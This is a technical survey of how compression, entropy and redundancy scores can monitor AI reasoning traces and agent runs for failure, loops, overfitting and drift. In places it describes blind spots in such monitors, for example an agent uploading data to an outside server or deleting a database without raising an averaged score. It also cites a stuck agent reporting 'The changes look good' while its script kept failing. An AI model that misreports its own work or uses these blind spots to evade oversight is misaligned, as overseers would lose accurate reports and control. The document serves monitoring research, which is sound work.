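Each of the two drops of about 7 points amounts to only about two problems out of thirty, so the large collections give a better estimate of the change in accuracy. Across some 130,000 problems, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 62.2% on one collection and from 48.4% to 47.3% on the other.

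Removing the most predictable 80% of steps never removed more than 45% of the tokens, so the predictable steps tend to be short. Accuracy depended heavily on which steps the researchers removed. When they removed steps at random, accuracy started to fall at about 40%. When they removed the highest-entropy steps first, accuracy fell immediately, and past 40% the model did worse than with no reasoning.

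Most steps in an ordinary, successful trace are predictable, so a monitor that flags every low-entropy passage would constantly flag good reasoning.

### Redundant steps can still be necessary

The pruning test shows that a model can do without those steps when it reads a finished trace. It doesn't show that the model could have reached the answer without writing them, because the remaining steps may contain results worked out in the removed ones. Li and colleagues also trained the 7B model to skip such steps while reasoning, which reduced its token use by 35% to 57%. Accuracy rose slightly on GSM8K but fell by about 2 to 6 points on the three harder sets.

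Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time-for-Accuracy*, separate these two situations. They deleted the opening steps of human-written solutions to GSM8K problems. A model was almost always right when it only had to read the answer off the remaining text, but its accuracy dropped markedly when it had to solve the problem again from that text.

They explain the difference with logical depth, an idea from the physicist and computer scientist Charles Bennett. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces an output, whereas logical depth is how long a program of about that length has to run. The short program that prints the digits of pi, for instance, must do a lot of computing. A program that stores the digits would finish faster, but it is far too long to count toward logical depth.

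The definition works less well for a single small number, because a program that prints "17" is both short and fast. Wang and colleagues therefore assumed that a model uses a general procedure rather than stored answers to individual problems. They gave Llama-3.1-8B lists of whole numbers between −9 and 9 to add up. The answer is always short, but the natural method takes one step per number.

| Numbers in the list | Accuracy with no written steps | Accuracy with all steps written |
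|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.4% | 100% |
| 8 | 8.2% | 85.8% |
| 16 | 3.8% | 75.0% |
| 32 | 1.2% | 57.6% |

Giving the model part of the working does not help much either. For lists of 32 items, the researchers took 288 cases that the model had solved with full working, gave it the first four steps of each, and told it to answer without writing any more. It got none of them right.

The written steps of a running total are nearly identical lines, so they would compress well. A model that can add also has little uncertainty about each line, since the previous line determines it. Both scores would mark these steps as redundant, yet the model fails without them. A step can contain no new information in Shannon's sense and still be necessary for the computation. How much a model needs to write down depends on the model, and a stronger one could presumably add more numbers without writing out the steps.

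One of the CogniLoad traces in Kaiser and colleagues' paper is a less clear example. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had to decide whether a rule about people in yellow underwear applied to a man called Alexander. It noted that rule 8 had changed his underwear to grey, then went through rules 9 to 56 one at a time, writing that each "didn't" change it. It concluded that the rule did not apply, which was consistent with its notes. The passage compresses to almost nothing, but the same text could have come from carefully checking all 48 rules or from just continuing the pattern without looking at any of them.

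### Valid steps that say little

Human reasoning contains plenty of redundancy too. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (Lee and Yu, 2026) presents an automatic method that labels each step "keep", "merge" or "prune". It flags steps that closely resemble the one before, have little to do with the question, are predictable for their length, or barely change the overall meaning of the text so far. On human-written GSM8K solutions, it labelled only about half of the steps "keep". It labelled 184 of the other 11,899 steps "prune" and the rest "merge". One step labelled "merge", for example, restates "Child = 4" as "Ticket is $4".

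No person judged those steps, so "about half" depends on the method's thresholds and could include many false alarms. Lee and Yu's evidence that the labels are useful comes from a different set of solutions, written by Llama-3.1-8B. Merging and pruning shortened its GSM8K solutions by 31%, and accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 81.1%. Deleting half the steps at random shortened them by about the same amount but cut accuracy to 66.7%.

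Deleting the steps that made little progress, instead of merging them, lowered the score by 5.38 points. Some of these steps are evidently necessary, for instance because they give a number the name that a later step uses. A redundancy score can therefore be evidence that a passage could be shorter, but not that the model should have left it out.

Tools that check correctness have the opposite weakness and can miss redundancy. Lee and Yu inserted exact copies of steps into correct solutions and tested several models trained to judge reasoning step by step. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge failed to flag 84% of the copies, presumably because a correct step is still correct when repeated. Lee and Yu's own method caught every copy. It also caught 98% of the steps that repeated an earlier one in different words, which a file compressor would often miss. Redundancy and validity are separate properties,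 so measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the other.

### Progress towards an answer

Another approach is to check after each step whether the reasoning has made the answer any clearer. Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, had Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o solve competition maths problems and split their solutions into steps. A third model, Qwen3-8B, read the question and the first k steps. Guo then measured how uncertain it was about each token of the final answer. The fall in this uncertainty from one step to the next is the step's information gain:

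> information gain of step k = H(answer | question, steps 1 to k − 1) − H(answer | question, steps 1 to k)

Uncertainty fell step by step in correct solutions. In wrong solutions to problems from the harder subjects, it usually stayed flat or rose. In the easier subjects, it often fell in wrong solutions too, but stayed higher than in correct ones. The wrong solutions were also longer.

These curves are averages over many problems. The right and wrong solutions mostly belong to different problems, so some of the gap between them could come from differences in difficulty. The averages also don't show how often a single solution with falling uncertainty is correct. The method requires the correct answer, which Guo fed to Qwen3-8B one token at a time to take the measurement, so it is suitable for research but not for monitoring a new problem.

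Guo also measured the probability that Qwen3-8B gave to the correct answer, which should rise as a good solution progresses. This probability did not consistently separate right solutions from wrong ones, and was often higher for the wrong ones. That is hard to reconcile with the entropy result, which is a good reason to repeat the experiment with other models.

A stretch without progress isn't necessarily a bad sign. In the human-written solutions to the same problems, uncertainty dropped sharply in the first few steps and then levelled off. Guo attributes this to people narrowing down the answer early and filling in the working afterwards.

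### Certainty is not correctness

On multiple-choice questions, a monitor can measure a model's uncertainty from how the model spreads its probability over the options, without knowing the correct answer. *Think or Not?* (2025) measures this uncertainty after every step. It also defines a "targeted" gain, which is how far a step moves the model towards the correct option. Calculating this gain requires the answer.

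Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 25% to each of four options, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. After one step, it assigns 70% to option B and 10% to each of the others, which lowers the entropy to 1.36 bits. The information gain is 0.64 bits whether or not B is correct. If B is correct, the step nearly triples the probability of the right answer, but if C is correct, it lowers that probability from 25% to 10% while making the model more certain.

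Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* that falling entropy does not by itself imply progress towards a correct answer. They state that it would be a useful signal if the log-probability of a correct answer also rose on average across the steps that reduce the model's uncertainty, even if it fell at some of them.

Whether a model's growing confidence tracks the truth depends on its training. Learning to predict ordinary text doesn't tie the two together, whereas training on worked solutions that end in correct answers encourages the link. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested sixteen open-weight models on four benchmarks. In base models, which haven't had this further training, falling entropy did not reliably go with a rising probability of the correct answer. The link was generally stronger in models with further training,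 and in a controlled experiment it emerged as a model learned from example solutions.

The link can also weaken when the problems are too hard for the model. This limits its value for monitoring, since a warning would be most useful on those problems. A threshold tuned on questions a model usually gets right may fail on the ones it usually gets wrong.

Information gain can find weak points in a model's reasoning when the answers are known and there are many examples. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) measures how much each type of step raises the log-probability of the correct answer, averaged over many problems. Steps with low gain tended to be the ones marked incorrect in PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled individual reasoning steps. Because the gain is averaged over a type of step, it can show that a model is bad at, say, division, but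 not that the division in a particular trace is wrong.

### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

So far, "good reasoning" has mostly meant reasoning that ends in the right answer, because that is easy to check. But a trace can reach the right answer through faulty steps. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small language models, about the size of GPT-2, on artificial school maths problems in which a program can check every step. The program checks that each step uses the right quantities, that the trace has already defined them, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the trace ends with the quantity the question asked for.

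The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and every example trace was valid. On new problems of that size, correct answers and valid traces nearly always went together. On the hardest test problems, which needed 23 operations, the model answered 58% correctly, and 31.6% of those correct answers came with an invalid trace.

More than half of those invalid traces contained no mistake in form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantity somewhere. In one of the paper's examples, the correct step adds Q and w, and an invalid version adds A and w. The result is the same because Q and A both equal 21. Swapping one letter for another barely changes the compressed size, and a reader who checked only the sums would also miss the error.

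Puduppully and colleagues then deliberately damaged the training traces. In one version, they paired each problem with the trace of an unrelated problem. The resulting model never produced a valid trace but still correctly answered 82% of problems within its training range. Most of its correct answers were on short problems that it could evidently solve without a useful trace. On problems with 15 operations, its accuracy was 20%, not much better than the roughly 15% it would get by always answering zero.

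In another version, they shuffled a small part of the text in the training traces, at a rate of 10%. This model did as well as the one trained on clean traces, scoring 60% on the hardest problems against the other's 58%, and again none of its traces passed the check. Heavier shuffling reduced accuracy, which fell to 28% on the hardest problems at a shuffling rate of 30%.

The 31.6% figure comes from tiny models in an artificial setting, so it is not an estimate for the reasoning models that people use. A compression score that predicted correct answers perfectly would still rate all of these invalid traces as good. Testing whether a model's stated reasoning is valid therefore requires data in which people or programs have checked the steps, not just the answers.

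## Predicting failure in long agent runs

A model solving a maths problem writes its whole trace, but in an agent run much of the text comes from files, error messages and test results that appear between the model's own sentences. The scaffold also influences how much the model writes before each action.

Mehtiyev and Assunção compare two runs on the same one-line bug in Django, a Python web framework, both using the SWE-agent scaffold. Claude 4 Sonnet solved the task in 37 actions. It browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and ran several checks. GPT-4 took 36 actions. It found the right file but edited the code many times, producing 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's tests. Length can't separate these two runs, but a measure of repetition might. Several studies have linked repetition to failure, though most counted words or actions rather than using a compressor.

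### Vocabulary in coding agents' reasoning

Thakur (2026), in *What 48,000 AI Agent Trajectories Reveal*, downloaded 48,580 public runs by 134 agent systems on SWE-bench Verified and extracted more than 40 measures of behaviour. The most consistent predictor of success was vocabulary richness, the number of distinct words in the agent's reasoning divided by the total number of words. Thakur studied it in detail on 2,904 SWE-agent runs, in which the models reason at length in ordinary prose:

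| Vocabulary richness | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Below 0.18 (lowest quarter) | 10.7% |
| 0.18 to 0.27 | 24.2% |
| 0.27 to 0.37 | 33.1% |
| Above 0.37 (highest quarter) | 60.2% |

A monitor that flagged the lowest quarter of these runs would be right 89% of the time, compared with 68% if it flagged runs at random, since that is the share of all these runs that failed. The monitor would miss two thirds of the failures.

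Vocabulary richness is related to compressibility but differs from a compressor score, for example by ignoring word order. If a trace repeats one 50-word paragraph ten times, shuffling its 500 words leaves the richness unchanged but makes the text much harder to compress. Thakur's figures therefore don't show how well zlib would do on the same runs.

Richness also depends heavily on length, because a common word such as "the" counts as distinct only once, however long the text. Successful runs tend to be shorter, which by itself raises their richness. Thakur measured the gap between successful and failed runs with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. Controlling for length reduced the gap from 0.89 to 0.59. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, these gaps would give AUROCs of about 0.74 and 0.66.

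Task difficulty could explain some of the remaining gap, since Thakur did not compare runs on the same task. Another result in the study shrank once difficulty was taken into account. Agents that searched the code before their first edit succeeded 12 to 13 percentage points more often than those that edited first, but only 1 to 2 points more often among tasks of similar difficulty.

Richness predicted success in all seven pairs of model and scaffold that Thakur checked, but much more strongly in some than in others. Cohen's d was 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.22 for GPT-5, equivalent to AUROCs of roughly 0.70 and 0.56. Both models ran in the OpenHands scaffold, so the difference can't be due to the scaffold alone.

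### A stuck run

One of Thakur's examples is a run with very low richness, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, running in SWE-agent, tried to write a script to reproduce a Django bug. At steps 47, 49, 51 and 53 it wrote "The changes look good", but the script kept failing with the same error. In its last 15 actions, the model repeatedly edited the script, ran it and got an error, with nearly identical code each time. The run failed after 56 steps. Its reasoning contained 127 distinct words out of 2,195, a richness of 0.06.

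A compressor would probably detect this loop easily. The sentences after "The changes look good" also recur. For example, "The script now includes a proper app configuration" appears at steps 49 and 51, so zlib could copy long stretches from a few steps earlier. In a successful run with the same model and scaffold, the agent kept mentioning new files, classes and ideas, and finished in 18 steps.

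The stuck agent kept approving its own changes, although Thakur notes that its hedging language also increased. The tool output shows more clearly that nothing had improved, because the same error kept coming back. A detector that reads both the actions and their results can use this evidence.

### Repeated actions with identical results

*DeLoop* defines a looping action as a repeat of an earlier tool call, with the same arguments and exactly the same output. It classifies any run with at least one looping action as looping. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it had not marked that server as visited.

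The requirement for identical output matters because about 30% of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls returned something new. A score based only on the calls would wrongly count these as wasted steps. Adding a fingerprint of each output to the action log would avoid this.

Looping becomes more common when an agent loses part of its history. Long runs can exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so many scaffolds replace older steps with a summary. The researchers tested this on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into interactive tasks. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% when the scaffold summarised any history longer than 4,096 tokens. Lowering that limit to 2,048 tokens raised the loop rate to 64.7%.

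To find out why, they deleted the record of the most recent tool call from 300 summarised histories. The model then repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was present. However, 62.7% of runs still looped when the summaries included a ledger of past actions.

Repetition caused by lost history doesn't always lead to failure. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), shortening an agent's history to a tenth of its length raised the number of tool calls from 39.5 to 77.1 per run, mostly because the agent had to look things up again. In another condition, calls rose from 32.7 to 59.7 and the agent still completed 97% of its tasks. A new memory setting could therefore trigger a compression flag even if the agent's success rate barely changed. The compressor also needs the complete saved log, because a summary may leave out the repetition.

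On CodeGym with summarised histories, runs with loops failed more often for all six models that *DeLoop* compares:

| Model | Failure rate with a loop | Failure rate without a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |

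These figures combine easy and hard tasks, so task difficulty may explain part of each gap. A loop is more informative for a strong model, which otherwise rarely fails, than for Qwen3-8B, which usually fails anyway.

The researchers also trained the Qwen models to avoid loops, which gives some evidence on whether loops cause failure. Each training example paired a looping action from the model's own runs with the later action that broke the loop, and the model was trained to prefer the second. Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. Loops in that model therefore seem to be mostly a symptom of being stuck. Removing them may just make the model give up sooner, since its runs shrank from 15 steps to fewer than 5. The 14B and 32B models gained about 7 percentage points in success, so loops probably did cause some of their failures.

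The link between loops and failure also appears outside coding. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.69 between how often an agent's trials contained action loops and how often it succeeded. Adding moderate random error to the agent's observations was associated with fewer loops and more successes, perhaps because the errors interrupted its repeated actions.

### Why a common habit makes a poor alarm

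Many agents repeat the same type of action when they are working well. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, built TraceProbe, a tool that uses fixed rules to find patterns in coding agents' actions. They applied it to 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified, in which five combinations of model and scaffold each attempted all 500 tasks. One pattern, the "search loop", is a series of at least ten searches or file reads with no edit or test in between. It occurred in 41.1% of successful runs and 56.1% of failed ones.

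That gap looks useful until one counts the alarms. There were 1,815 successful runs and 685 failed ones, so the rule flags about 746 successes and 384 failures. Only 34% of its alarms are correct, and 27% of all runs failed anyway. As a detector of failure it has an AUROC of about 0.58. TraceProbe's other repetition rules do little better:

| Pattern | Successful runs | Failed runs | Correct alarms |
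|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 searches or reads in a row | 41.1% | 56.1% | 34% |
| Same file read 3 times within 10 actions, with no edit to it | 34.0% | 44.7% | 33% |
| Same search made twice within 10 actions | 9.6% | 11.4% | 31% |
| At least two cycles of reading a file, making an edit that fails or is undone, and reading it again | 5.0% | 8.8% | 40% |

The last rule is the most accurate, probably because it requires evidence that the edits didn't work, but it catches fewer than one failure in ten.

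An agent that reads ten files before changing anything may be lost, but it may also be being careful. Among the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, those that waited longer before their first edit tended to solve more tasks (rank correlation 0.68).

Task difficulty explains part of the gap as well. Search loops occurred in 34.2% of runs on tasks that people expected to fix within 15 minutes and 67.6% of runs on tasks they expected to take over an hour. If search loops depended only on Shu and colleagues' three difficulty levels, they would occur in about 43.5% of successful runs and 49.8% of failed ones, which would account for about 6 of the 15 percentage points. Shu and colleagues present these patterns as clues to difficulty and a way to choose runs for inspection, and they don't claim to predict failure.

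A compression score could also treat reads of ten different files as ten reads of the same file, unless the action log gives each file its own number.

The rates also depend on the scaffold and the benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly reread files in 43.6% of runs with the OpenCode scaffold and 16.9% with Claude Code, although its success rates with the two scaffolds were similar. Search loops occurred in 65.0% of all runs on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 45.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

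### Disorderly runs that pass

A run can also pass its tests after a disorganised process, which complicates any comparison between repetition and success. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,815 OpenHands runs by eight models on 47 tasks. Its method labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. It then merges several successful runs on the same task into a branching map of routes that worked, and scores other runs by how closely they match the map and how orderly they are.

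Of the 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7%) scored low enough to count as a "Lucky Pass". The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Sahoo and colleagues divide these runs into five groups:

| Type of Lucky Pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated, poorly organised attempts until one worked | 42 |
| A partial fix that the tests did not catch | 41 |
| A short run with no checking | 19 |
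| A valid but unusual solution | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

A compression score would be most likely to catch the first group, the lucky runs that retried an action without diagnosing what had gone wrong. These runs wasted 11.4 steps on average, compared with 2.7 in the best-scoring runs. The score would be less likely to catch the other groups, because a short run with no checking contains little text to compress, and a partial fix may come with ordinary text.

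Only 42 of the 1,136 passing runs belong to the first group. If a flag caught them, a test against pass or fail labels would count every one as a false alarm, even though the flag had correctly identified bad work. However, a fixed cutoff decides which runs get the Lucky label. People checked the labels on individual actions, not the verdict on each run, and the 15 runs with unusual solutions may have nothing wrong with them.

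### Code length and outcomes

No published study appears to have run zlib or a Lempel-Ziv phrase count over whole agent runs and tested whether the scores predict success. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) applies gzip to material from 223 coding runs, but to measure how much space is saved by replacing a judge's written comments with standard codes. The savings were about the same for passing and failing runs, but this is only weak evidence about how repetitive the runs themselves were.

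The closest substitute is a code length for action logs. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, reduce each run to a list of activities and count how often each activity follows each other one. The counts give probabilities, and the average code length of a run with T steps is

> code length per step = −(1/T) · sum over all steps of log₂ p(activity | previous activity)

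With labelled runs, one can fit one probability model to the successes and another to the failures, then check which encodes a new run in fewer bits. Suppose successful agents follow an edit with a test 80% of the time and with another edit 20% of the time, while failing agents do so 40% and 60% of the time. A second edit in a row then takes 2.3 bits to encode under the success model and 0.7 under the failure model, so it gives 1.6 bits of evidence for failure. A test after an edit gives 1 bit of evidence for success.

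Unlike a plain redundancy score, this method determines which group a run resembles. In the example above, it could even classify endless alternation between edit and test as success. Cho and colleagues combine code lengths with other features of the same kind and predict failure with an AUROC of up to 0.94.

That figure may largely reflect task difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, used benchmarks on which the same model attempted the same task several times. When they calculated AUROC over all the runs together, more than 99.9% of the comparisons were between runs that differed in task or model. On one set of SWE-agent runs, a predictor given only each model's failure rate on each task had an AUROC of 0.945, even though it could not distinguish between runs of the same task by the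 same model.

They then trained predictors on the opening turns of each run, using features such as message lengths, error words, repetition and the variety of tools. These are the results for the same SWE-agent runs, which came from three Llama 3 models:

| Turns observed | AUROC, all runs | AUROC, same model and task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

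The signal grows as the run goes on, but it never appeared in 67,074 OpenHands runs by a Qwen model, where the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 throughout the first 20 turns. Srinivasan and colleagues also found no early signal, but the same OpenHands runs made up the largest part of their data, so the two results aren't independent.

Repetition was only one of several features in these predictors, so a compression ratio alone is unlikely to predict failure much better than they did. The weak within-task result for repeated commands in the CoderForge data is consistent with this.

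Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and found that stopping runs early helped agents solve more tasks only if the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. A weaker signal can still be useful if it only decides which finished runs a person reads first, because a false alarm then wastes some reading time but doesn't end a run that would have succeeded.

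### Compressing the result instead of the trace

Description length can also measure how briefly someone could explain what an agent found. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used it this way in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, for agents that do machine-learning research. One agent tries many ways of training a model and scores each attempt on a validation set, data kept out of training. After enough attempts, a high score may reflect quirks of the validation set, which is called overfitting.

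To check whether the first agent's winning strategy depends on details of the validation set, a second agent reads the first agent's transcript and describes the strategy in at most 32 tokens. A third agent then trains a model from that description and the training data, without seeing the validation set or the first agent's code. If this model scores about as well as the first agent's, the strategy can't depend on many details of the validation set, because the description is too short to contain them.

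For a model that the third agent trains from a description of at most B tokens, the gap between its error rate on the validation set and its true error rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

> √( ((B + 1) · ln V + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and n is the number of validation examples. For a 32-token description, with a vocabulary of 100,000, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 6 percentage points. For a description as long as a typical 115,000-token agent run, the limit exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

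Across eight datasets, the third agent used the 32-token descriptions to match the original score to within 5% at 38 of the 41 points where the first agent had improved its best result. Bertran and colleagues then deliberately caused overfitting by giving agents direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of the 102 points where these agents improved their best result, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data. The third agent, now working from descriptions of up to 128 tokens, failed to reproduce the score at all 38 of these points and at 6 of the other 64.

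About 86% of those alarms were therefore correct, although the overfitting was blatant. The check also takes a lot of compute, because an agent has to train a new model each time, and it only works when another agent can rebuild and score the result. It doesn't depend on how repetitive the transcript is, so an agent that honestly retried one idea fifty times could pass, and one that trained on the validation examples would probably fail even if its reasoning was varied and fluent.

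## Detecting drift and unauthorised actions against a record of normal behaviour

Suppose an agent prepares a sales report every night. It reads three files, edits a summary and emails it to the same manager. One night it reads the files and edits the summary as usual, but then uploads everything to an outside server. Neither log contains a loop and the two compress about equally well, so recognising the second run as unusual requires knowing what the agent normally does.

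To detect drift or an unauthorised action, a monitor has to measure how poorly a record of normal runs predicts a new run, rather than how repetitive the new run is. A loop can be normal by this measure, for example if the agent always checks a server forty times while it waits for a job to finish.

### Scoring a run against earlier runs

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect runs by the same model, in the same scaffold, on the same kind of task, and have people confirm that the agent behaved acceptably.
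2. Clean every log in the same way, for instance by replacing timestamps with placeholders.
3. Set some of these runs aside. The others form the reference record.
4. Score each held-out run against the record, and use these scores to set the alarm threshold.
5. Score new runs in the same way and flag those above the threshold.

A run can be scored by its normalised compression distance (NCD) from reference runs, which is low when compressing two texts together saves a lot of space. Normal runs also differ from one another, so averaging the distances to the few closest reference runs is safer than relying on one. NCD also rises when the texts differ in length. If a run compresses to 100 bytes, and a reference run that contains all of its text compresses to 1,000, the distance is (1,000 − 100)/1,000 = 0.9, even though the shorter run contains nothing new. The reference runs should therefore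 be about as long as the run being scored.

Another score adds the run to the end of the whole record and counts the extra compressed bytes:

> novelty = [C(record + run) − C(record)] / C(run)

A value near 1 means the record doesn't help to compress the run, and a value near 0 means the record already contains almost everything in the run. If each action is encoded as one letter, zlib's 32 KB window holds about 800 runs of 40 actions. Long reasoning text needs a compressor with a larger window.

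For action logs, the code length per action that Cho and colleagues calculated would also work, with the probabilities fitted to normal runs only.

The number of held-out runs limits how low the false-alarm rate can be set. If a new normal run is no different in kind from the n held-out ones, it has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring higher than all of them. Flagging only runs that score above all the held-out ones therefore gives the lowest available rate, which is 1% with 99 held-out runs and about 5% with 20.

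The record also goes out of date. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same calls to a set of agent tools over 77 days and counted seven tools whose responses drifted. It left out three others, including a file-system tool whose output had changed only because something changed on the computer running the test. If the log includes tool output, changes like these can raise an alarm even though the agent is behaving as before. Any update to the model, prompt, scaffold or tools is therefore a reason to collect new reference runs. Replacing old runs automatically is risky, though, because slow drift would become part of the record.

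### NCD between an agent's own comments

*Interaction Theater* (Shekkizhar and Earle, 2026) used NCD to measure how much agents vary what they write on Moltbook, a social network whose members are all AI agents. The dataset contained about 800,000 posts and 3.5 million comments from three weeks in early 2026. Each agent with at least ten comments received a score, the average NCD across 30 random pairs of its comments. An agent that posts the same text everywhere would score close to 0.

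Most agents were evidently not reusing a template, since the median score was 0.833 and 67.5% of agents scored 0.8 or more. Another 29.0% scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and only 3.6% scored below 0.5.

The values are hard to interpret because the comments are short. The median comment has 22 tokens, and Shekkizhar and Earle rejected NCD for comparing comments with posts because the compressor's overhead dominates at that length. The same overhead affects the distance between two comments. Suppose two comments have nothing in common, and gzip compresses each to 80 bytes plus its 18-byte wrapper. The joined text needs only one wrapper, so the distance is 80/98, or 0.82, instead of 1. A score of 0.83 could therefore be close to the highest that short comments can reach.

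Varied comments were often poor. About 65% shared no distinguishing vocabulary with the post they appeared under, and a language-model judge classed 28% of a sample as spam and 22% as off-topic. The comments also repeated what other agents had written. Shekkizhar and Earle measured this with the novelty formula above, treating the earlier comments under a post as the record. On average, the fifteenth comment was 38.9% new and the thirtieth was 13.2%. Part of that fall occurs because the compressor has more text to refer back to as the thread grows, but the share of new words fell similarly, from 32.3% to 9.7%.

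The average distance between random pairs of comments does not measure drift, because it ignores the order of the comments. Suppose one agent alternates between two templates for three weeks, while another uses the first template for ten days and then switches permanently to the second. If each agent uses both templates equally often, they get the same average distance, although only the second has drifted. Comparing the distances among early comments with the distances between early and late ones would reveal the switch, because the second agent's early comments would be nearly identical to each other and far from its late ones.

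### How many actions it takes to notice a change

A small change in behaviour can take a surprisingly long log to detect. Suppose an agent has four types of action, and a change makes it run fewer tests and more network calls:

| Action | Normal share | Altered share | Bits under the normal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Edit | 30% | 30% | 1.74 |
| Test | 15% | 10% | 2.74 |
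| Network call | 5% | 10% | 4.32 |

The last column gives the code length of each action, log₂(1/p), using the normal shares. A normal run averages 1.65 bits per action and an altered run 1.73. A code designed for the altered behaviour would need 1.69 bits, so using the normal code for it wastes about 0.04 bits per action. This excess code length is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the altered behaviour from the normal one. Only the actions whose shares changed contribute to it:

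> 0.10 · log₂(0.10/0.15) + 0.10 · log₂(0.10/0.05) ≈ 0.0415 bits

Stein's lemma, a result in statistics, relates the excess code length per action to the length of log needed. If the chance of missing an altered run stays fixed and the actions are independent, the lowest achievable false-alarm rate falls roughly as 2^−(number of actions × excess code length per action). A false-alarm rate of 1% is about 2^−6.64, so the monitor needs about 6.64/0.0415 = 160 actions.

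That figure is rough because the lemma describes how fast the error rate falls in long logs and leaves out smaller factors. A direct approximation shows that the best possible test would catch about three quarters of altered runs with 160 actions and a 1% false-alarm rate. Catching 90% would take around 240 actions.

The best possible test also requires knowing the altered shares in advance, which a real monitor wouldn't. A monitor that flags a high average code length would catch only about 15% of altered runs after 160 actions, and would need about 1,200 actions to catch three quarters. It would also miss an agent that gets stuck and only reads, because that agent would average 1 bit per action and so look more normal than a normal run.

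The monitor does better if it estimates the excess from the run itself. It counts the run's actions, calculates the code length those frequencies would give, and subtracts it from the code length under the normal model. For the agent that only reads, the result is one bit per action. For the altered agent in the table, this test would catch about half the runs after 160 actions.

All these figures assume that each action is independent of the ones before it, which is rarely true of agents. An agent often runs a test because it has just made an edit, and network calls may come in bursts. If the agent repeated every choice four times in a row, 160 actions would contain only 40 separate choices, and the monitor would need about 640 actions to gather the same evidence. Using probabilities that depend on the previous action corrects for some of this, and can also reveal changes in order that leave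 each action's overall share the same, such as testing before edits instead of after them.

Checking the score after every action also increases the risk of a false alarm, because each check could trigger one. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection, which aims to detect a departure from a baseline quickly while limiting false alarms. The running total that *Circular Reasoning* used as an early warning for loops is a standard method of this type.

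Averages are also poor at detecting a single unusual action. Suppose an agent deletes a database, and the reference record contains 10,000 actions but no deletions. If unseen actions are treated as if each had occurred once, the deletion takes about 13 bits to encode. Spread over 160 actions, that adds only 0.08 bits to the average, which is within the normal variation between runs. A monitor should therefore also check the most surprising single action. In this case, though, a list of the tools the agent has used before would catch the deletion just as well.

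### Drift measures that don't use a compressor

*Agent Drift* proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability. They include the similarity in meaning between answers to equivalent requests, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence of tool calls into another, and how often people have to intervene. The measures fall into four weighted groups: response consistency (0.30), tool use (0.25), coordination between agents (0.25) and behavioural boundaries (0.20). The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index then covers windows of 50 interactions and signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

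Combining so many measures can hide a serious change in some of them. If all three tool-use measures fell from 1 to 0 and everything else stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold, so an agent could start using completely different tools without setting off the alarm. Because all of the paper's results are simulated, there is no evidence that these weights and this threshold suit real agents.

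*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) compares each user prompt with short descriptions of good practice and of bad practice, such as "I see systemctl active and assume deploy succeeded". It compares them using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The score is the prompt's similarity to the three closest good examples minus its similarity to the three closest bad ones. Because the system reads the user's prompts and not the agent's actions, it warns that a request resembles past trouble but doesn't measure whether the agent has changed.

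The paper's abstract reports an AUROC of 0.83 on held-out prompts from real coding sessions, but the section on that test lists the results as still to come. The same system scored 0.835 on 100 prompts that Wang wrote. The 0.83 is therefore weak evidence of how well the system works in real use. Adding examples based on its mistakes raised the score on those 100 prompts to 0.92, but Wang warns that this is not a fair estimate for new data. Simple keyword matching scored 0.62.

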